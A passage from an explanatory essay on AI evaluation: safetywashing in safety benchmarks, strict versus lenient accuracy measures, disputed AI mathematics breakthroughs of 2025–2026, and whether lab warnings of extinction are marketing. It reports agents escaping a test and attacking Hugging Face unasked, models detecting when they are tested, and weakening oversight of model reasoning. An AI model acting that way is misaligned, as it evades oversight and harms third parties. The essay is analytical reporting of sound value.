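| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge that would help make a weapon | −88% |

For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The first four safety benchmarks therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than capability tests did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

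The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers, about 70% of them are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which also improves when a model is right more often. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer could train a larger model, report its better Brier score, and truthfully claim an improvement on a recognised measure of calibration, even if the model's confidence had become no better a guide to whether its answers were right.

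A property can be valuable despite a high correlation. A model that avoids misconceptions is safer for someone asking about medicine, whatever the reason for the improvement. But the score is poor evidence of a developer's effort, because a careless developer with a larger model would report the same gain. Capability can also increase some dangers, as the results on sycophancy and weapons show.

Several of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which also produces benchmarks. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, helped create both WMDP, which the researchers judged resistant to safetywashing, and ETHICS, which they judged very prone to it. The fact that they criticised ETHICS is some evidence that they weren't just promoting their own tests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones.

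Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why people apply the safety label to work that doesn't deserve it. Companies want to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Readers tend to treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, even if the same paper would pass for ordinary capability work had someone else written it. Researchers also present their projects as safety work to appeal to grant-makers who have set aside money for safety.

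A grant-maker or reviewer can quickly see that a proposal mentions safety and promises a higher score on a recognised benchmark, but needs data on dozens of models to work out whether larger models would soon reach that score anyway. An applicant who expects a quick assessment therefore gains more from calling the project safety research than from choosing a problem that scale won't solve, and may sincerely believe the description. Ren and colleagues support this with reasoning rather than a survey of grants, so it isn't clear how much money has been misdirected. As a simple remedy, they ask anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, which would let reviewers see the problem without doing the analysis themselves.

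### Right once or right every time

Developers usually report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can leave out. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put all 544 questions to 18 models, six times each, and used the results to estimate three measures. The most lenient requires at least one right answer when a model tries all four questions in a group four times. The strictest requires all 16 answers to be right.

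| Model | At least one of 16 right | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 74.8% | 25.6% |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these columns. The first makes a small, cheap model look almost as good as the best one. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% by the usual measure, but averaged 86% when every answer had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are 6.6 points apart on a single try and 29.4 points apart on the strictest measure. Someone who checks every answer can mostly rely on the middle column, but a company that wants to leave a model running unattended needs the last one.

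These figures would be too pessimistic as a guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so a customer who works only with text would see fewer errors. On the 136 original questions, individual volunteers working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether the volunteers could answer 16 times without a mistake.

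Kelly and colleagues have published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them. Google, which employs the researchers, is one of those developers, and a Google model marked the answers. The researchers still ranked two OpenAI models above all of Google's, a result Google had no commercial reason to want.

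## Announced breakthroughs in mathematics, 2025 and 2026

Anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof, whoever paid for the work, so mathematics gives AI companies a chance to impress people who distrust their test scores. In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, the reporter Joseph Howlett says the companies have "fixated on mathematics". In 2025 the public still had to take parts of the companies' announcements on trust. By late 2026 the biggest results came with proofs that a computer could check, and people argued mostly about credit, cost and motive.

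### Two gold medals in three days

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets the world's best school mathematicians six problems, each worth 7 points, in two 4.5-hour sittings. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an unreleased model had solved five of the six within the same time limits, writing its proofs in English. Each model scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year.

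OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony. It had recruited three former medallists to mark the answers. Google DeepMind waited until Monday, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its answers by the same rules as the students'. Some people close to the event said the organisers had asked companies to wait a week so that the students could enjoy the attention. OpenAI replied that the organiser it dealt with had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said pointedly that his company had waited for permission.

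Official marking made Google DeepMind's claim easier to believe at first, but this soon mattered less because both companies published their proofs and mathematicians could mark them themselves. OpenAI got the first headlines by announcing two days earlier. A company that suspects its rival has the same score has good reason to announce quickly, because a second gold medal is much less newsworthy.

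Readers couldn't tell from the proofs how many attempts the models had made, and the companies disclosed little about how the models had produced them. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that weekend that a human team would also do much better if its leader gave the students several days, submitted only their best answers, or quietly withdrew when they failed. In *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an essay in Scientific American, a mathematics professor likewise put more weight on how the models got their answers than on their scores.

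### Ten problems that other people had solved

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that records which are open. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he and a colleague had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems listed there as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems.

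Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he knows of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher who had promoted the result, acknowledged that the model had found only solutions already in the literature. Finding them was still useful, since Bloom hadn't known about them.

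Weil's claim was very easy to refute because it was about named problems on a website whose owner was paying attention. Someone trying to deceive people would probably have chosen something harder to check, so he more likely misread Sellke's careful wording. But people at a company have less reason to double-check a claim that makes their product look good.

In 2026 AI solved a problem that Erdős had posed eight decades earlier, and for which he had offered $500. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) quotes Bloom as writing that AI is helping people "to more fully explore the cathedral of mathematics". His praise is more credible than praise from OpenAI's staff, because his earlier correction showed that he would object to a false claim.

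### What a Lean proof certifies

The companies' most famous results of 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Anyone with the file can repeat the check without trusting its author or understanding the argument. A Lean proof is therefore a very pure case of verifiable disclosure, in which a company can withhold information but can't falsify it.

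Lean can't check whether definitions mean what readers think they mean. Suppose someone proves that every fluid flows smoothly forever, but the definition of a fluid accidentally covers only fluids at rest. Lean would accept the proof, and the theorem would be true but useless. People still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

This happened in a mild form with Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each problem. OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross, who kept it private while they examined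 it. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but the harder question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests, a problem that Lean cannot detect.

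Mathematicians disliked the secrecy. In a statement posted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an advisory group on mathematics and AI argued that there was no scientific reason to wait once the Lean version was complete, since finishing it had been OpenAI's stated reason for the delay. The committee thought the flaws it had found justified a short delay, but agreed that it shouldn't set such a policy by itself. On 25 November it released everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed.

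A critic quoted that day by theHigherGeometer called the whole exercise a publicity stunt. OpenAI had said some of the extra material proved the existence of a theory that completes the Standard Model, physicists' account of the known particles. The critic objected that the construction contains no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles their mass. The objection does not affect the Yang–Mills proof, but if it is right, OpenAI greatly overstated a formal result.

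### Two refutations and one date

On the day of the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI also released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The solver has to decide whether any set of answers meets every condition. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so adding some fixed number of variables always doubles it. With the new algorithm, the number of extra variables needed to double the time keeps rising as the puzzles get bigger. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

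This refutation came with a public Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Because the proof was public, people could start to understand the result at once, while outsiders were still waiting to see the Yang–Mills proof.

Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the same month. It stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. If so, the two companies reached a historic result at nearly the same time, and Anthropic was first or close to first.

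A correct proof can't show when somebody found it. A second refutation in late October also wouldn't establish that Anthropic worked independently, since other researchers improved on OpenAI's within days. Anthropic could have proved the date by publishing a hash on 16 October, as it had done for the software flaws found by Mythos Preview. Without a hash, readers must rely on Anthropic's word, and both companies gain from an early date. However, Anthropic would take a considerable risk by inventing a date, because its staff would know and some might say so.

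### A rumour and ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled another Millennium Prize problem.

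OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the work began on 1 September, when the company's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been resolved. That day they began trying a stronger model, in training since 28 August, on every open Millennium problem and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents, copies of the model working together, soon solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started.

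OpenAI later realised that the exaggerated rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it learned this only on 6 September, when it approached them about announcing their results together. It had therefore raced to match a result that the pair didn't have, so Ding's example of a response to a rival's progress was partly a response to false news. Anthropic may not have been competing, since The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the pair worked privately, without official backing from either employer.

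Buckmaster and Alpöge published first, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck's account of their private discussions differs. Whoever is right, a famous proof would be a poorer advertisement for OpenAI if one of its authors worked for a rival.

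The origin of the ideas is also uncertain. Buckmaster and Alpöge used OpenAI's products, among others, and built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa on how an outside force can make a fluid break down. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use a company's tools on unpublished discoveries.

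Lean can't answer most of the questions that a customer, an investor or a fellow mathematician might ask about the proof:

| Question | Does the Lean check answer it? | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal theorem follow from the axioms? | Yes | Writing and checking the Lean version took 17 hours |
| Is it the official problem? | Only if the definitions match | It matches versions C and D of the official statement |
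| Did people help? | No | Staff assigned different versions to different groups, moved agents to the best prospect and passed useful ideas between groups |
| How much computing did it take? | No | About 130 billion tokens of output |
| What else did the agents try? | No | All the other open Millennium problems, plus some easier ones; the whole effort used about 300 billion tokens |
| Did it draw on other people's unpublished work? | No | Nobody looked at the pair's work, but indirect help through training data is possible |

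OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing so much of this, including facts that make the result look less effortless, but it didn't say how much the work cost. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* says the computing probably cost millions of dollars. At Anthropic's price of $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, 130 billion tokens would cost about $16 million, though a company pays much less than the retail price to run its own model. Solving the problem in four days took thousands of agents and a team of people to direct them, but someone who reads only that AI solved it in four days may imagine a chatbot answering a question.

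### What the mathematicians objected to

Mathematicians had begun to organise before any of this. In June 2026 a working group that grew out of a conference in the Netherlands published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans, and asks anyone who uses AI to actively try to find and cite the work behind a result, because models often fail to. It also objects to companies announcing results by press release "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, gave Scientific American the example of Google DeepMind, which announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three Olympiad problems but took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

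The Navier–Stokes announcement came within three days of the proof. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* notes that the Clay Institute, by contrast, requires publication in an approved outlet and at least two years of scrutiny before it will consider paying. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. It gave up little, because $1 million is small beside its computing bills and a claim would have prolonged the argument over credit.

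On 11 September, three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao, one of the 25, reproduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They argue that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. To solve a famous problem, people used to have to invent new methods, which others then discussed, simplified and taught to students. A hurried machine proof can remove the open problem without producing new methods or leading to that later work. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

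The medallists have something to lose, since solving hard problems made many of them famous. But they conceded that AI can solve such problems, which is what people worried about their status would most want to deny. Tao is especially hard to dismiss as an opponent of AI because, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, he had been optimistic about the technology for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

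OpenAI published a large collection of manuscripts on 6 October. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work, and that the advisory group had specifically told companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. Gambhir (2026), a particle physicist, described the release in the satire *Why are we even doing all this?* as 700 barely readable facts compiled to excite investors before a share offering. Mathematicians have limited time to read, so the size of the release makes it harder to believe that the company's main aim was to help them, though it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

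### The case for the companies' work

Not every leading mathematician agreed with the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, argues that mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those, like him, who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group that their attitude was wrong. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him free early access to models but had never paid him. He also leads a group trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how humans do it, and the success of language models has removed one of the main reasons for that work.

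Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind offers a defence from inside the industry in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and thousands of pages. He says they could interpret a machine's proof together in the same way. His employer profits if people believe this, but the precedent is real, and the quick simplifications of the 3-SAT refutation support him. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, adds that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium problems and offered a million dollars for each. Companies are therefore not solely to blame for treating the problems as trophies.

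The proofs also gave the public reliable information about AI's progress. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single new result was a world-beating breakthrough. Five months later, OpenAI settled Navier–Stokes with a model it had not released, so without the announcement outsiders would have underestimated how fast AI was advancing. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) answers the common suspicion that alarm about AI is just company hype by saying that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves. Forty-two of them wrote to the Royal Society's president to say that the pace worried them.

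### Why a true result can still be an advertisement

OpenAI wrote that its goal in releasing the Navier–Stokes proof was to report on the progress of its models. Buyers and investors can't follow the proof, but they can recognise a problem with a million-dollar prize, so a company that wants to impress them will choose famous problems before useful ones. It can do this without saying anything false. The Leiden group objects that such announcements turn particular mathematical tasks into a measure of how well commercial products reason in general.

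As with selectively reported tests, a success is weaker evidence if the company picked it from many attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 famous problems, its developer will have at least one proof to announce about 64% of the time. Quadrupling the model's chance on each problem to 20% raises that only to about 99%.

The Navier–Stokes proof remains overwhelming evidence that AI improved between 2025 and 2026, because earlier models had almost no chance of solving any problem of that kind, however many they tried. It is much weaker evidence of how often the new model succeeds, or of what it can do for someone with one question and a modest budget. A project called First Proof is a better guide to both, because a company that takes such a test can't decide afterwards which questions count. According to Scientific American, the project's mathematicians chose the problems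 themselves, at about the level they might give a talented graduate student.

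## Resignations, surveys and the charge that warnings are a sales pitch

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and explained why in posts on X. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that could improve itself and that neither was acting responsibly. He also wrote that the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

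Many people thought warnings that AI could cause extinction were a sales pitch, or would work like one. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way they can check a proof, so listeners have to rely much more on what they know about the speaker.

### A week of warnings

Two days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab could responsibly keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer. He was worried about alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and about how to check whether it had worked. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Pachocki reported that this was becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. He called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety standards. He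 also wrote that OpenAI was nonetheless steering its research towards self-improving AI, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and kept his job, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Paul Christiano, who once worked on safety with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

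On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. His second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test that summer and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, and Anthropic promised to arrange this at once. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments to seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

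These warnings had some support among staff. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research. But both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so sceptics could easily argue that the warnings were meant to attract investors.

### Four steps from danger to disbelief

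The sceptics' argument, put as a series of steps, runs like this:

1. A machine that could kill everyone would have to be extremely powerful.
2. Investors, customers and recruits reward companies that they think have powerful machines.
3. So people at AI companies gain by warning of extinction, whether or not the danger is real.
4. So their warnings deserve little belief.

The idea predates the current companies' share offerings. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He meant mainly academics and journalists who accepted a company's claims about its product's abilities but described the results as terrible instead of wonderful. A critic who says that an advertising algorithm can control people's minds, for instance, helps the algorithm's owner. Vinsel's best point is that boosters and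 critics both skip the question of whether the machine works. Similarly, people who debate whether superintelligence will be kind or cruel take for granted that somebody is about to build it.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the industry's warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. Companies with enormous valuations need to sell an enormously powerful technology, and customers may reason that an AI capable of ending civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as email. Serazio doesn't claim that the warnings are false.

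Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but thinks their belief is useful to the industry because it justifies building the technology. The argument is that if reckless people are going to build dangerous AI anyway, conscientious people should build it first, and they will need a great deal of money to do it. OpenAI's founders used this reasoning in 2015, shortly after Google bought DeepMind.

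Seymour also argues that the danger itself is imaginary. In his view, a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and researchers mistakenly describe a regular pattern in its outputs as a goal, then treat that "goal" as a cause that could produce others, such as avoiding shutdown. This argument is about machines, so its merit doesn't depend on whether anyone makes money from AI. But even if he is right, a system without goals can still do harm. A thermostat heats the house without wanting anything, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage whether or not they had goals.

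Seymour and Serazio concede that the speakers may be sincere, so defenders of the warnings can't answer them by proving sincerity. They have to show that the motive is weaker than it looks, or that people without it give the same warnings. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) tries to do both in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He distinguishes three things the companies might be doing (selling the product, distracting people from present harms, and getting regulators to shut out competitors). He calls all three stories clearly false, but the evidence against some is stronger than the evidence against others.

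### Does fear sell the product?

The first step of the argument is partly right. An AI could hardly escape human control without being very capable, so Amodei's fear of a hostile swarm implies he expects such capability soon. But the September warnings were also about unreliability, which is a poor selling point. A business that wants an agent to process invoices learns from the Hugging Face attack that agents are skilled, but also that they may do something nobody asked for. Coxon told reporters that models now routinely know when someone is testing them, which gives customers reason to trust published test results less.

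Serazio's own research is some evidence of what the companies think customers want to hear. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He describes advertisements in which people use AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, a company spending millions on an advertisement would presumably appeal to that fear.

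Fear has certainly raised money from some investors. Elon Musk helped to fund OpenAI in its early years while saying that AI, unlike climate change, could make humanity extinct. But he may have given the money to reduce that danger, not because he expected it to bring large profits. Alexander cites an incident from 2017, reported by The New Yorker, in which Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI, proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help them raise more money. This is one participant's memory of a quarrel, but it suggests that Brockman did not think warnings attracted investors, since he would not have needed to ask if he had.

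None of this rules out Serazio's version, in which the warnings help to sell AI by accident. Anthropic's expected valuation rose during a year of alarming announcements, but so did its sales, and no one has separated the effect of the announcements from that of the sales.

### Does it distract from present harms?

In the distraction version of the charge, worrying about extinction leaves people less attention for the harm AI is already doing. Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the companies themselves pose the greater threat. Seymour calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage.

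Survey experiments give little support to the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential dangers made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. AI researchers also seem able to worry about both. In the 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart published with colleagues, more than half the respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

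But these studies measure what people say they care about. They don't show how newspapers use their limited space or how legislators use their limited time. Alexander's opponents could fairly ask how much space was left for data centres and copyright in the week after Coxon resigned.

### Does it capture the regulators?

Alexander thinks regulatory capture is the most popular version of the charge. If the public believes AI is dangerous, governments may allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a careful case of this kind. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also argues that everything in Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race and already did the kind of testing it wanted governments to require of others.

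Amodei's text partly supports Karpf, because it says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together, so it loses little by recommending this. But a sincere company that feared being overtaken would recommend the same thing, as Anthropic did when it made its promise to delay conditional on what its competitors did, so the proposal is poor evidence of either motive.

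Karpf's objections to the embedded evaluators are more specific. He argues that supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and heavy fines back them up, whereas the evaluators depend on Anthropic's permission. If they earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers pay them as much as the engineers, they will hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron, which failed to stop a huge fraud. These objections are good reasons to give evaluators legal powers and public funding, but they are weaker evidence of a plot, because Amodei also called on governments to make the scheme compulsory for other companies, and in November he published proposed principles for legislation.

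OpenAI's conduct fits the capture theory badly. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards, which he says outside auditors could enforce. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that wanted expensive rules to shut out small competitors would have welcomed these proposals. The lobbying suggests that Pachocki's essay was a poor guide to what his employer would do, which is a reason to distrust OpenAI but not to think he exaggerated the danger.

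Alexander's shortest reply is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Warnings do carry risks for a company, since they may bring unwelcome laws, frighten customers and lead good researchers to resign. In September the American government reacted by rejecting a slowdown, because China wouldn't join it. Still, companies do foolish things, and this reply works only against deliberate plots. A sincere warning can help sales without anyone having planned it.

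### Experts who don't own the companies

The best way to test step 3 is to ask people who don't gain from the warnings. Alexander says that unaffiliated experts are just as worried as company staff, citing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. Hinton is an awkward example because, as Alexander mentions, he had worked for Google for ten years, and he began his public warnings as he left. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is a better one. LeCun isn't worried, although he runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander notes, and by the sceptics' logic ought to be spreading alarm.

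Academics on the other side are easy to find. At a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), Ramón López de Mántaras, emeritus professor at Spain's national research council, said of the warnings that "there is marketing, there is distraction". Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela saw no basis for saying that humanity was on the brink of an existential risk, but thought the risks to computer security were serious. Barro complained that governments had neglected academic research on AI, so professors have interests in this debate too. Either side can keep adding names, so a survey is the obvious way to find out how common each opinion is.

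### What researchers tell surveys

Alexander relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2024 it questioned 1,580 people who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

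The sales-pitch argument applies much less to surveys. AI Impacts pays its respondents the same whatever they answer and reports totals instead of names, so an individual can't win customers or investors by sounding alarmed. The results may still be skewed by who chooses to answer.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method using the previous survey, from 2023, which was very similar. The organisers looked up everyone they could find who had published at six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and offered them $50 each. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The organisers randomly varied the wording of the questions to test whether it affected the answers, which it did to some extent. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median was 5% for most versions and 10% for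 one.

Only 2,778 people, 15% of those invited, took part. If everybody else thought the danger was zero, the share of all researchers who put it at 10% or more would be between 6% and 8%. That assumption is unrealistic, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't reply. Self-selection can have an effect this large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at a Harvard event on the subject that answered nearly the same question before the speakers began. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

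AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that its result came from a sample full of worried people. Hardly anyone dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction, and only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", the median answer was still 5%.

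The same finding gives the number less weight as expert opinion. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, their 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, was critical. AI Impacts itself doesn't regard the forecasts as reliable, and says they are valuable because they disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried. They do disprove it, and that claim is what matters for the sales-pitch argument.

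A survey from University College London seems to contradict this. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that existential risk is not the main worry for most of them. AI Impacts objects that only 4% of those invited replied, though it runs a competing survey and so has a reason to stress this. The two results are compatible in any case. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in some distant decade may well name misinformation when asked for their greatest worry. Asking for a probability makes people consider a risk they might never have raised in answer to an open question.

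So concern is widespread but mostly moderate among researchers who have little to sell. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is much weaker evidence for a claim like Coxon's, that AI could kill everyone by 2030, because most of the survey questions set no such deadline.

### Sincere believers whom investors chose

Alexander also replies that the leaders were worried long before they had companies. He links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky. At the time, OpenAI didn't exist and Amodei had no job in technology. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI safety research by 2016. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI opened, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

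This rules out the theory that they made up their fears to sell a product. But Rosenstock's evolutionary argument suggests another way for incentives to shape what the public hears, which is that investors may have selected people who already believed. Suppose 1,000 people might have founded AI companies, and 100 of them are convinced that AI will soon be immensely powerful and therefore dangerous. If investors back 10% of the convinced and 1% of the others, they fund 10 believers and 9 others. Believers then make up 53% of the founders, though they were 10% of the candidates. These believers are all sincere and held the belief before they had a company, and the percentages would be the same if the belief were false.

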